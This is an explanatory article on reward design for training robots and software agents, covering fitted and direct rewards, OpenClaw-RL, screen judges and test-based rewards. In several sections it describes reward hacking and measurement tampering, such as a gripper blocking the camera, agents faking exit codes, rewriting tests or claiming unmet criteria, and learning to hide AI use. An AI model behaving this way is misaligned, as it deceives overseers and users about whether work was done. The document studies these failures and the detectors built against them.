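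Some algebra shows which policies the reward favours. With a discount of 0.9, the formula is the same as

reward = −0.1 × d(after) + [d(before) − 0.9 × d(after)]

The part in brackets is a shaping term, a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The rest is a penalty on every step, proportional to the predicted number of steps left. The robot therefore does best by quickly reaching situations from which the demonstrators would soon have finished. It does almost as well by reaching a situation that the network mistakes for one of these. If the network wrongly predicts one step left, the penalty is 0.1 per step, compared with 2 per step when it predicts twenty.

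The same prediction is also used to detect success, and the attempt ends once d falls below a small threshold. The researchers found this more reliable than training the model separately to judge whether the task was finished. They computed both signals with a frozen copy of the model, so changes to the policy could not alter the network that scored it. The reward is *fitted* because it comes from a network trained on demonstrations.

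### Twenty hours with blocks, eight with a banana

In the main real-world test, robots followed instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". One person looked after three or four robots, mostly retrieving fallen blocks and reshuffling the tables, and gave no scores. Over about 20 hours, spread across five days, the success rate rose from about 62 percent to about 87 percent.

Practice added only about 3 percent to the number of recorded episodes for this type of task. Policies trained on 80 percent of the demonstration archive started at almost the same success rate as policies trained on 20 percent. There were only three real-world runs, but practice helped more than extra demonstrations by a margin too large to dismiss as noise.

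The researchers then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which was not in any of the demonstrations. A banana spins when the arm pushes it in the wrong place. Over about eight hours on two robots, success rose from 63 to 85 percent as the policy learned to push at the middle or the tips. The reward network had not been trained on this task either, so its predictions had to draw on its pretraining on images and text from the web. In simulated experiments with the blocks, a reward network without this pretraining gave little improvement when demonstrations were scarce, which supports that explanation.

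Ghasemipour and colleagues also report limits to the method. In the peg task, none of the four cameras could show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so they had the simulator add a small bonus when it did. A real robot would need another sensor to supply that information. Success rates could also fall if practice continued after they had peaked. The researchers describe this as over-optimisation of the reward and have not established its cause.

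### π∗0.6 and the person who keeps score

π∗0.6, a model from the San Francisco robotics company Physical Intelligence, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two arms. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a training method called RECAP, in which a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward. A successful ending subtracts nothing more, while a failure subtracts a large amount. The reward is *direct* because it comes straight from the person's label and the number of steps.

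One verdict on an attempt that lasts several minutes gives little information about any single movement. The company therefore trains a value function on the images and instructions from all the attempts so far. The function predicts the number of steps remaining, expressed as a negative number, and gives very low values to attempts that are likely to fail. Suppose the value is −60 and rises to −45 ten steps later. The robot took 10 steps, but the predicted number remaining fell by 15, so it did 5 steps better than expected. This difference is called the advantage. If the value had risen only to −55, the advantage would have been −5.

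RECAP then turns the advantage into a text label. During training, the model receives "Advantage: positive" with actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" with the rest. It learns to produce both kinds of action, and operators set the label to positive when they deploy the robot. *ExToken* (2026) notes that this lets the method learn from both good and poor attempts without explicit policy-gradient optimisation. Avoiding that optimisation helps because the way π∗0.6 generates movements makes their exact probabilities hard to calculate. In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, a version of PPO that used the same data completed far fewer items per hour than RECAP.

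An expert watches some of the attempts and can take over when the robot goes wrong. RECAP marks every correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes the expert always acts well, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that interventions vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and the robot improves its speed and finer details through its own practice.

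The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso on a commercial machine, 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt and 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box. Practice roughly doubled the number of shirts and espressos it completed successfully per hour, and about halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations for the task. Final success rates were above 90 percent on all the main tasks except folding varied laundry. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

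Amin and colleagues report practice in attempts instead of hours. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised output by 50 percent, so the method does not depend on experts taking over. Each round of box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but was double the starting level after the second.

Another experiment shows how closely a robot's learned behavior depends on what counts as success. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

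People still have to label the attempts, make corrections and reset the scene, which is labour that the steps-to-go method avoids. But the labels also protect against misleading camera images. If the value function wrongly scores a posture as close to success, people label attempts that end in that posture as failures, and the next round of training can correct the prediction. Google DeepMind's frozen network was not corrected this way. Ghasemipour and colleagues themselves suggest labelling the robot's own attempts and training the network on them.

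### Reward models for many robots

In 2026 several groups tried to replace the separate classifier for each task with one reward model for many tasks and robots. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 vision-language models on human-checked recordings of real robots. A model with eight billion parameters, trained specifically to assign rewards, beat much larger general-purpose models. More accurate rewards produced better policies in simulation and on a real robot, and even small reward errors could noticeably hinder learning.

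Archives of demonstrations contain few failures for a reward model to learn from. According to *Yuheng* (2026), RoboReward's developers created more by changing the instructions attached to recordings and by cutting recordings short. A video of a robot picking up a cup becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to pick up a spoon, or if the video stops before the gripper closes. The developers of another model, DenseReward, generated failures in simulation.

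*TOPReward* (2026) needs no task-specific training. It estimates progress from the probabilities that an existing vision-language model assigns to possible next tokens, and it could track progress across 130 real-world tasks on several types of robot. Its estimates still depend on how well the underlying model interprets the scene.

By July there was enough of this work for a survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026). One unresolved problem is how to define "progress". If a demonstrator hesitates for ten seconds, a label based on elapsed time counts the hesitation as progress. The steps-to-go method has the same weakness because its labels also measure time. *Yuheng*, published in November, instead labels progress by what the robot has accomplished and gives the model reference images of the task's stages.

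### Mistakes that training finds

Suppose a success detector is wrong about one image in a hundred. If its errors were independent, an attempt with 100 images would produce at least one false alarm 63 percent of the time. But real errors tend to cluster: a detector might be right about nearly every image but always wrong when the gripper hovers over the target and hides the block. A policy that reaches this position by accident will learn to return to it because the detector rewards it. Tests on demonstrations would miss the problem because a person steering the robot has no reason to hover there.

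Changes in lighting or viewpoint have more varied effects. *Yuheng* reports that some older visual rewards, which measure how similar an image is to the goal, become less reliable when the lighting, camera angle or type of robot changes. In RoboReward's tests, results also differed widely and unevenly between robots and scenes.

With steps-to-go rewards, the timing of the change matters. If a new lamp makes every prediction five steps too high, the error cancels out in the subtraction and the rewards stay the same, but the success detector may never fire, so the robot keeps working on a finished task. If a cloud darkens the room halfway through an attempt and raises the prediction by five, the action at that moment wrongly loses five points. Such accidents average out over many attempts, but an error that the robot can cause with its own movements does not, because training makes those movements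 more common.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case, from a joint project with DeepMind in which a reward model learned from people's choices between short video clips. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the object. This fooled the evaluators, so the behaviour earned a high reward. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

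A second camera at the side would probably have exposed the trick as well. π∗0.6 has a camera on each wrist and one between its arms, which should make it harder to hide a gap between gripper and object. But more views help only if the scoring network or the human rater uses them, and some positions may still look right from every camera.

### Tampering with the measurements

A more capable robot could defeat extra cameras by interfering with them, for instance by holding a photograph of a folded shirt up to each lens. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as subverting several measurements at once so that they falsely indicate a good outcome. The line between tampering and ordinary reward hacking is blurred, since the 2017 gripper also changed what the camera could record. The difference matters most to developers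 who add sensors as a safeguard, because tampering can defeat all of them together.

The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built four text-based datasets to test whether such cases can be detected. In the clearest one, a short Python program represents a vault containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and the program then takes three measurements: the hardness of the contents, their shine, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description, so all three measurements indicate a diamond even though it is gone.

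The researchers train the detector without the true answers for the harder programs. The training data consist of 5,000 simple programs whose measurements are known to be genuine and 20,000 harder programs in which a tenth of the measurements have been faked. The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements from the code. To do this well, the model may have to represent both whether the diamond is there and whether something has interfered with the checks. They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to pick out the fakes.

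One way to train the probe is to use examples of failed tampering. If the hardness check indicates a diamond but the shine check doesn't, at least one of them has probably gone wrong. A probe that learns to recognise these contradictions may also respond to successful tampering, where all the checks agree. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so guessing would score 0.5.

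On the diamond programs, four techniques clearly beat simple baselines. The probe for botched tampering also did best on a set of stories in which an AI with a profit target might forge bank records instead of earning the money, though it was far from perfect. No technique offered a significant improvement on the dataset closest to current practice, in which programs pass their tests but are wrong.

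These results are only weak evidence of how well detection would work on a robot. The researchers constructed the fakes themselves instead of training an agent to tamper, and every example was text. The approach also requires several independent measurements and a set of cases known to be free of tampering. A laundry company could provide both by adding cameras and having people inspect some of the shirts. It is much harder to see how to get them for a goal such as good scientific advice.

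In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) have since tested detectors that look for unusual internal activity in models deliberately trained to give wrong answers under certain conditions. The detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all tasks and models. They concluded that such methods might be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and ways to evaluate them.

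*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that "the sensors indicate a diamond" and "there is a diamond" can agree in every training example, just as "steps logged" and "steps walked" did for the fitness tracker. The method learns several possible concepts that disagree on new cases. In the vault, those disagreements could help identify which programs deserve inspection, but somebody would still have to decide which concept was intended.

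*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent rewrites the software around it, later versions inherit any tampering, so the damage can build up from one round to the next. A robot could face a similar problem if its developers retrained its reward network on attempts that the same network had scored. Each failed attempt scored as a success would become a training example, and the next network would be more likely to reward similar failures.

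## OpenClaw-RL, which turns replies, terminal output and screens into rewards

Software agents get much of their feedback in words, such as error messages and users' complaints. Most agents use this feedback only to choose their next action. OpenClaw-RL, which researchers at Princeton University released in March 2026, also uses it to retrain the model while people are using the agent.

OpenClaw-RL is named after OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, but the project has no direct connection with OpenClaw's core team, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. Its developers, Wang, Chen and colleagues, call the next-state signals that agents usually discard "free, naturally occurring training signals". *Position* (2026) argues more generally that those who ignore feedback after release "leave performance on the table indefinitely".

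### What comes back after an action

OpenClaw-RL covers five settings. In each, a judge model reads what followed the agent's action, with instructions about what to look for.

| Setting | Next-state signal | Signs of success | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user's reply | The user moves on or says thanks | The user complains, asks for a change or repeats the request |
| Terminal | Shell output and an exit code (0 normally means success) | Output consistent with progress | An error, or no progress |
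| Graphical software | A new screenshot | Visible progress towards the goal | No visible effect, or lost progress |
| Code repair | Command output and test verdicts | Useful information or a sound edit | A failed command, a repeated mistake or needless reading |
| Tool calls | The value that the tool returns | A result that helps with the problem | An error or an unhelpful result |

OpenClaw-RL has four parts that run at the same time without waiting for each other. One answers requests, one runs the software environments, one judges past actions and one trains the model. A user can therefore get a reply while the judge is still scoring the previous one. Running the parts this way also keeps the data close to on-policy.

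### Votes on each action

In conversations, the judge votes +1 for a good action, −1 for a bad one and 0 when the evidence is unclear. The system can collect several votes and use the majority as the reward. The reward is *direct* because the judge is a ready-made model.

The judge's instructions are to treat every request for a change as negative feedback. This catches criticism from polite users, who often ask for a correction without complaining. It also penalises the agent when users change their minds. If a user asks for a blue chart, gets one and then asks to see it in green, the agent receives a −1 even though it did what the user first asked.

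### From a correction to a hint

The user's message often shows what would have been better, which a vote of −1 can't. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge model condenses the message into a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Read the file before answering." The system adds the hint to the original request and uses the same model to calculate how probable each token of the original answer would have been with the hint present.

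Researchers call the model with the hint the teacher and the model without it the student. The method is on-policy distillation: the student learns from the teacher's assessment of text that the student wrote. For each token,

advantage = log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the original answer opened with a guess about the file, and the student gave its first token a probability of 0.5. With the hint, the probability falls to 0.05. The advantage is the natural logarithm of 0.05/0.5, or −2.3, so training makes this opening less likely. A later token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets an advantage of +0.7, whereas a vote would have given both tokens the same number.

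*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses the same comparison but gives the teacher the user's raw message. In one example, a user asks for a more direct answer, and the comparison penalises the filler words while reinforcing the answer itself. The paper also shows that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, this training implicitly maximises the user's unstated reward.

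One of those assumptions is that the model treats the message as guidance. A model that only predicted text might infer from "I asked for one word" that the answer before it was long, which would make a long answer more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues instruct the model to use the message as a guide. Rewriting the message as a hint avoids most of the ambiguity, but relies on the judge to write a good hint.

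Other work supports the idea that models learn more from detailed feedback than from a right-or-wrong reward. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model on a separate critic's step-by-step comments on its reasoning. It scored 16 points higher than a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward, and 5 points higher than one whose teacher had a reference solution. The comments changed token probabilities mainly where the reasoning failed.

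### Combining votes and hints

OpenClaw-RL trains on a weighted sum of two losses (quantities that training reduces) because nearly every action can get a vote, but only some replies contain a usable correction. The vote part raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer, and the hint part adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. If the user only repeats the question, the hint part is zero.

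The first version of the system added the vote to each token's advantage, with equal weights. With a vote of −1, the two tokens in the example above would get −3.3 and −0.3. The second still becomes less likely, but the effect is much weaker than on the first.

The developers filter the hints because a bad hint can do more harm than no hint. The judge writes no hint when the next state contains nothing useful. The first version dropped hints of ten characters or fewer and used the longest of the rest. A revised version instead compares the student's most likely tokens at each point with the teacher's under each candidate hint, and uses the hint with the greatest overlap.

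To some extent this favors hints that change little, but the teacher can only score the answer the student already wrote. If a hint calls for a completely different answer, the teacher and student diverge at the first token, and the teacher scores the rest as a continuation of an opening it would never have written.

The revised version also clips the gap between teacher and student at a fixed size. Without a limit, a token whose probability drops from 0.5 to 0.00001 would have an advantage of −10.8 and outweigh the votes. In one comparison, answers grew steadily longer without clipping until half of them reached the length limit, compared with a fifth when clipping was used.

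A hint can also give away too much. When the system trains on mathematics problems, the judge has the correct answer, but its instructions forbid revealing it in the hint. For tool calls, they forbid including numbers or code that appear only in the tool's result. *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that the student can never match the teacher exactly because it cannot see the hint. Early in training, the useful part of the guidance dominates, but later the student starts to memorise links between particular questions and the hidden information. *DOPD* (2026) similarly found that a better-informed teacher produced modest early gains followed by a decline.

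*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that the more information presupposes the solution, the riskier it is. By that standard, a hint such as "be less formal" is fairly safe, because it contains no solution and also applies to the next question.

### Adding the outcome to the votes

For agents that work through a long task, the developers add the outcome to the votes on each step. Their page on these agents, *OpenClaw-RL2*, gives the formula:

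reward for a step = outcome of the whole attempt + average of the judge's votes on that step

The system then compares each reward with those for the same step number in other attempts at the task. Suppose a screen agent makes four attempts, an outcome of 1 means success and 0 means failure, and the judge votes three times on the fifth step of each attempt.

| Outcome | Votes on step 5 | Reward | Compared with the average | Same comparison, outcome only |
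|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1, +1 | 2.00 | +1.33 | +0.50 |
| 1 | +1, −1, −1 | 0.67 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| 0 | +1, +1, +1 | 1.00 | +0.33 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −1, −1, −1 | −1.00 | −1.67 | −0.50 |

If training used only the outcome, it would discourage the good step in the third attempt because something else went wrong later. Adding the votes makes training encourage that step instead, and the doubtful step in the second attempt no longer gets credit for a success it may not have contributed to.

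The comparison is rough, since the fifth step might be opening a file in one attempt and running the tests in another. The developers chose it because situations in a terminal are hard to group by similarity, and they report that it works. The sum also gives the judge a lot of influence. With this coding of outcomes, a step the judge unanimously approves in a failed attempt gets a reward of 1, while a step it unanimously rejects in a successful attempt gets 0. In the first version's experiments, the judge voted three times on screen tasks but only once in the other settings, where a single mistaken vote could outweigh the result of the task.

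### Fitting a user's preferences

In the main experiment on personal agents, language models played three users. A student wanted help with mathematics homework in simple language, with every step shown. A teaching assistant wanted detailed, specific grading comments, and a teacher wanted friendly and patient ones. The users gave short, general instructions such as "make it friendlier" and could not do the work themselves.

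| Method | Average sessions needed to fit the user's preferences |
|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 |
| Votes alone | 14.1 |
| A memory method | 14.5 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 |

Combining votes and hints also worked best in the first version of the study, but the two ranked differently when used alone. An agent for a simulated student started with a personalisation score of 0.17. After 16 updates it reached 0.23 with votes alone, 0.72 with hints alone and 0.81 with both. The experiments differed in their users, measures and training details, so the results do not contradict each other. Together they support using both signals, but they make it hard to know which contributes more.

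The student in the first version also had a different goal, which was to get answers that did not look AI-written. The agent learned to replace bold text and tidy steps with casual sentences, and so became better at helping a student conceal the use of AI. The later student's instructions forbid asking the agent to hide its help. This makes the test more wholesome, but it does so by changing the user. A reward based on what a user likes does not check whether the agent should provide it.

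All three users were simulated, and each had one stable preference that it stated whenever the agent ignored it. Real people are less consistent, and many close the window without explaining what was wrong. In the first version, the language model that played the user also assigned the personalisation scores. In the main experiment, the same small model, with four billion parameters, served as both judge and policy. Such a judge may overlook the kinds of mistakes the policy makes, although replacing it with a model twice the size gave similar results.

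Kleine Buening and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence from real people. They trained models on 14,000 logged conversations between users and older OpenAI models. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers, the win rate of an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. A four-billion-parameter model improved from 37.9 to 46.1 percent but lost about a point on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Ordinary follow-up messages therefore contain a usable signal, even when they concern another model's answers. The study did not test whether a model can learn from its own users, because these users never interacted with the trained models ("Cursor's coding assistant, trained on what its users do" covers a model that learns from its own users).

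### Terminals, screens and tools

The evidence that votes help is weaker for longer tasks. In the paper's revised version, adding process rewards raised the score on tool use from 0.19 to 0.25 and on screen tasks from 0.31 to 0.33. The first version reported more than twice the tool-use gain, from 0.17 to 0.30. It tested tool use on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On a test of that size, a gain of 0.06 is about two problems.

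The developers evaluated the screen agent on tasks from its training set, leaving out those that involved the Chrome browser or several applications. Its score therefore shows that it got better at tasks it had practised, and even there process rewards added only 0.02. For terminals and code repair, the first version reported accuracy during training. According to The Decoder, accuracy rose from about 0.17 to just under 0.50 over 100 updates in the terminal, and from 0.05 to 0.18 over 35 updates in code repair. These results show that one training system can handle very different kinds of feedback, but not how well the agents would do on unfamiliar tasks. The judge can also misread screenshots ("Test results and screenshots as evidence of success").

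### Thanks for a failure

OpenClaw-RL's judge counts a thank-you as a sign of success. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what can happen when a system learns from such reactions for weeks. Small models worked on 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the true outcome determined which attempts were accepted, the average exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there, mostly because the models learned to complete a purchase.

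Kongsilp then used a separate, frozen model to read the reactions of simulated users, who were often polite about failures. Three of the five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each had trained on one to three messages in which a shopper who had received nothing warmly thanked the agent for trying and left, and the models had learned not to buy anything.

A new version of the judge first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict. This cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it misclassified as successes from 15.8 to 1.0 percent. Four of five runs came close to the true-outcome runs after two weeks, but then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although nearly all the attempts they trained on were real successes. The judge accepted only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp does not know whether having so few caused the decline.

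Interpreting users' replies more accurately cannot help when the users are mistaken. In a second test, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders but could not see the database. They sincerely thanked it after it had failed, and 80 percent of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 percent over 30 days. It also fell, to 13 percent, when the true outcome was used instead of the judge's verdict, so mistaken thanks may explain only part of the decline.

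OpenClaw-RL might be sturdier because its judge reads the agent's answer as well as the reaction, and because it learns from bad actions instead of only copying the ones that the judge accepts. But neither difference helps much when the answer says that a booking has changed and only the database shows that it hasn't. A larger judge would not necessarily solve the politeness problem either, because the 32-billion-parameter model used for Kongsilp's training data labelled about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval.

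### Corrections the model cannot yet follow

Hints also have a limit, which Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured on mathematics problems in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*. They first had models try each problem 128 times. On problems a model solved in more than 60 percent of attempts, on-policy distillation kept much of the benefit of a hint. On problems it never solved, the hint still helped the teacher considerably, but the student barely improved.

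This happens because the teacher assesses only what the student writes. If the right approach takes three unfamiliar steps, the student gets no useful guidance on the second until it has begun to produce the first. Hao and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching models invented facts with answers of 4 to 32 tokens. The models learned the short answers first, but answer length made little difference when they trained on text the teacher had written.

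The method finds the faulty passage, has the teacher rewrite only that part and trains the student on the rewrite. It keeps the student's own text up to that point, so the training examples remain close to what the student would normally produce. The method beat the strongest alternatives by 5.65 percent on mathematics and 2.65 percent on code.

This helps explain why OpenClaw-RL's personal agents adapted in about ten sessions. A language model can already write casually or kindly, so a hint only needs to make it do so more often. Teaching it a procedure it has never carried out would probably be much slower, and choosing hints for their overlap with the student's existing behavior might make it even slower.

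### Pleasing the judge, or the user

None of the published tests measured manipulation of users. The design offers some protection because it scores a conversational reply on what immediately follows, so an agent gets no reward for making a user dependent over several weeks. This restriction resembles MONA's and has the same gap, since a trick that works within one step still earns a reward.

One such trick was possible in the main experiment. The simulated users asked the agent to save its work to a file and were instructed to end the session once it said it had. They could not open the file to check, so their reactions could not have discouraged a false confirmation. There is no evidence that the agents learned to give one.

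In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on a judge's scores for meeting a list of criteria increasingly asserted that its answers met them, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could still give those answers high scores. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A similar rule would suit OpenClaw-RL, because its judges for screen tasks and code repair read the agent's own account of a step alongside the result.

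Step-by-step scores can reward other shortcuts. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one model learned to submit empty or nonsensical answers that its reward model scored highly. Another, trained with a different reward model, put its whole solution in one long step. In a terminal, an agent could add a suffix to its commands so that they report exit code 0 even when they fail. A careful judge might notice this, and the outcome reward would be 0 if the task failed, but the votes could still reinforce the habit.

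### Systems that followed

Several later systems address parts of the problem that OpenClaw-RL leaves open. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trains agents inside the software that people use to run them, including OpenClaw. It relies on automatically generated tasks instead of users' replies, and reinforcement learning made its agents more reliable than imitation alone did. The agents became better at checking their own work and completing plans with several steps, but remained weak at recovering from errors, which is a concern for anyone hoping to teach that skill through error messages.

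The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) groups OpenClaw-RL with MetaClaw, which combines a language model with a growing library of skills, and ClawGUI, which takes screen agents from training to deployment on real devices.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores what the agent learns in a memory. The agent gets feedback only after a task ends, as either a single verdict on whether the final database is correct or an externally supplied right answer. This avoids treating a customer's thanks as proof of success, but somebody has to supply the verdict. Using a memory also makes mistakes easier to undo, because an operator can delete a bad note. If the agent misreads a customer's thanks and the weights are updated as a result, the error is much harder to find and remove.

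## Test results and screenshots as evidence of success

People have to know that a task failed before they can delete a bad note or reverse a bad update. Software can provide better evidence of the outcome than a customer who is being polite. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, Hu, Liu and colleagues give changed web addresses and confirmed database transactions as examples. But they distinguish the full state of the software, including files, memory and databases, from the part an agent can observe.

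Suppose a user asks a phone agent to put a dentist's appointment in the calendar for Tuesday at three. The agent fills in the form correctly but never presses Save. The final screenshot shows the right title, day and time, but the appointment is not in the calendar.

### Three ways to score a screen

The most reliable reward for this task is a short hand-written program that searches the calendar's database and returns 1 if it finds the appointment. AndroidWorld and OSWorld, two widely used collections of tasks for phone and desktop agents, have checks like this. An agent that fills in the form but doesn't save it will fail. But a check covers only what the programmer thought of, so an agent that deleted another appointment along the way may still pass. As with robots, each task also needs its own program, and a language model can invent tasks much faster than people can write checks.

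Developers can instead train a reward model on attempts that people have labelled, which makes the reward *fitted*. One model can then score many tasks, but it may misjudge applications unlike those in its training data. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a seven-billion-parameter model built to judge screen agents correctly judged 54.9 percent of the actions in a benchmark of good and bad actions from recorded attempts. Approving every action would have scored about 53 percent. Training can still help, as on another benchmark where a nine-billion-parameter model trained on labelled steps slightly outperformed a model three times its size that followed the same procedure without that training.

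A ready-made judge model needs no labels and can score almost any task, but similar-looking screens easily mislead it. *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier judging methods on more than 300 recorded attempts at phone tasks. The methods were right 68 to 78 percent of the time, averaged over four judge models.

A judge does more damage by approving a failure than by rejecting a success and wasting a good attempt. If it approves an unsaved form, for example, it trains the agent to leave forms unsaved. One of the three methods rarely rejected a success but often approved failures. When Zhang and colleagues trained agents with it, the agents received high rewards but did worse than those trained with a more accurate judge.

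### Comparing the screen with a finished one

GSAR, which researchers at Wuhan University and the phone maker Xiaomi published in August 2026, gives the judge a picture of the finished task for comparison.

To get such pictures, the system explores an app at random and shows the screens to a vision-language model, which proposes tasks. GPT-4o attempts the tasks, and a filter removes attempts that seem to have failed. The attempts leave notes, contacts and other content behind, so later tasks start in an app that looks used. The system also makes completed tasks harder by adding steps or changing details, and saves each task's starting state so an agent can practise it repeatedly.

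The last screenshot of a successful attempt becomes the reference. Android lists the elements on the screen and their positions. The system numbers these elements, uses a model to pick the ones that matter for the task and draws boxes around them. For the dentist's appointment, the box would surround the saved entry on Tuesday at three. During training, the judge compares the current screen with the reference, reads the agent's earlier actions and outputs a *direct* reward of 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not.

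The researchers removed parts of this evidence to see how much each contributed to accuracy:

| What the judge sees besides the current screen | Judge with 8 billion parameters | Judge with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier actions | 64.4% | 76.8% |
| Earlier actions and a plain reference | 87.3% | 90.5% |
| A reference with boxes | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Earlier actions and a reference with boxes | 90.2% | 92.1% |

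Most of the improvement comes from having a reference, and the boxes add two or three points. The full method averaged 91.5 percent across four judge models.

Training with a more accurate judge still improved the agent less than training with hand-written checks. On AndroidWorld, the same starting agent's success rate rose from 26.7 to 30.2 percent with GSAR and to 32.8 percent with the checks. The benchmark has 116 tasks, so these are gains of four and seven tasks. Collecting the attempts for each training step took about 39 minutes with GSAR and 46 with the checks, because the checks had to query the phone repeatedly.

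It is less clear whether the agents learned anything they could use elsewhere. One agent practised half of the researchers' own set of 86 tasks. Its score rose by 23.2 points on that half, but by only 8.1 points overall. These figures imply that it solved ten more of the practised tasks and about three fewer of the others.

Using a single reference also works only if the task has a single correct ending. A saved appointment may look different in the month view, and a deleted one leaves nothing to put a box around. When the task is to answer a question, the judge may give the reward as soon as the right page appears, before the agent has answered. If the filter accepts an unsaved form as a success, the judge will compare every later attempt with that incorrect example.

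### Scoring actions in groups

GSAR's judge can indicate that an agent has finished, but not which of thirty actions helped. OpenClaw-RL's judge scores each action by what happens immediately afterward, but the purpose of a click may become clear only several steps later. Shang and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, therefore scores sequences of related actions together.

A judge model first reads the agent's comments on what it is trying to do and divides the attempt into groups that share a subgoal, such as opening the calendar or filling in the form. It then labels each action twice. One label records whether the action worked, and the other records what it contributed to the subgoal, from "milestone" to "harmful". A fixed table converts the labels into a score between 0 and 1. The judge scores each group in the same way and revises the group scores after reviewing the whole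 attempt. The two levels combine as follows:

reward for an action = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

If the agent fills in the form neatly but for the wrong day, typing the title might score 1 as an action while the group scores only 0.2. The reward is then 1 × (0.1 + 0.18) = 0.28. If the day were right and the group scored 1, the same typing would earn 1. An action that scores 0 earns nothing, however good its group is. The reward is *direct*, and training adds it to the outcome reward from OSWorld's hand-written checks, so the method still needs those checks.

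On the benchmark of good and bad actions, the method was right 81.2 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 71 percent for the same judge model under two standard sets of instructions. Under one of those sets, the judge approved 63 percent of the bad actions, but with grouping it approved only 27 percent. Grouping by subgoal also worked better than using fixed windows of five screenshots, which scored 73.4 percent.

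Judging every step of an attempt was much harder. On a second benchmark, the method caught 57 percent of the wrong steps, but only 31 percent of the steps it flagged were wrong.

Training on a web browser, a presentation program and a spreadsheet raised average success from 22.6 percent to 30.4 percent with outcome rewards alone and to 34.5 percent with both rewards. The additional gain of about four points is encouraging but uncertain, because repeated evaluations of the same trained agent varied by more than that.

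The grouping relies on the agent's own comments, and adding screenshots at that stage made the judge slightly less accurate. An agent might therefore learn to describe aimless clicks as parts of a plan. The later scoring uses screenshots, which should limit how much an agent could gain this way.

### From a test suite to a reward

Checking success in a terminal doesn't require interpreting pictures. A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. The program that runs the tests counts the passes and normally returns exit code 0 only if nothing failed. For a *direct* reward, developers can use either the exit code, which makes the reward all-or-nothing, or the fraction of tests passed. An agent that passes nine out of ten tests earns 0 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second.

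An exit code of 0 from an ordinary command is weaker evidence of success, because it usually means only that the command ran without reporting an error. For example, a command that deletes the wrong file can still return 0.

Code can also pass the tests without doing what the user asked. A model may memorise the answers or rewrite the test files, and the tests themselves may contain mistakes or omit requirements such as readable code. Wang and colleagues observe that such checks cover only a narrow part of the goal, yet developers often assume the resulting rewards resist hacking because a program computes them.

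### Tests that contradict the request

When an agent passes a test, it is usually hard to tell whether it did so honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flaw, so any pass broke the instructions.

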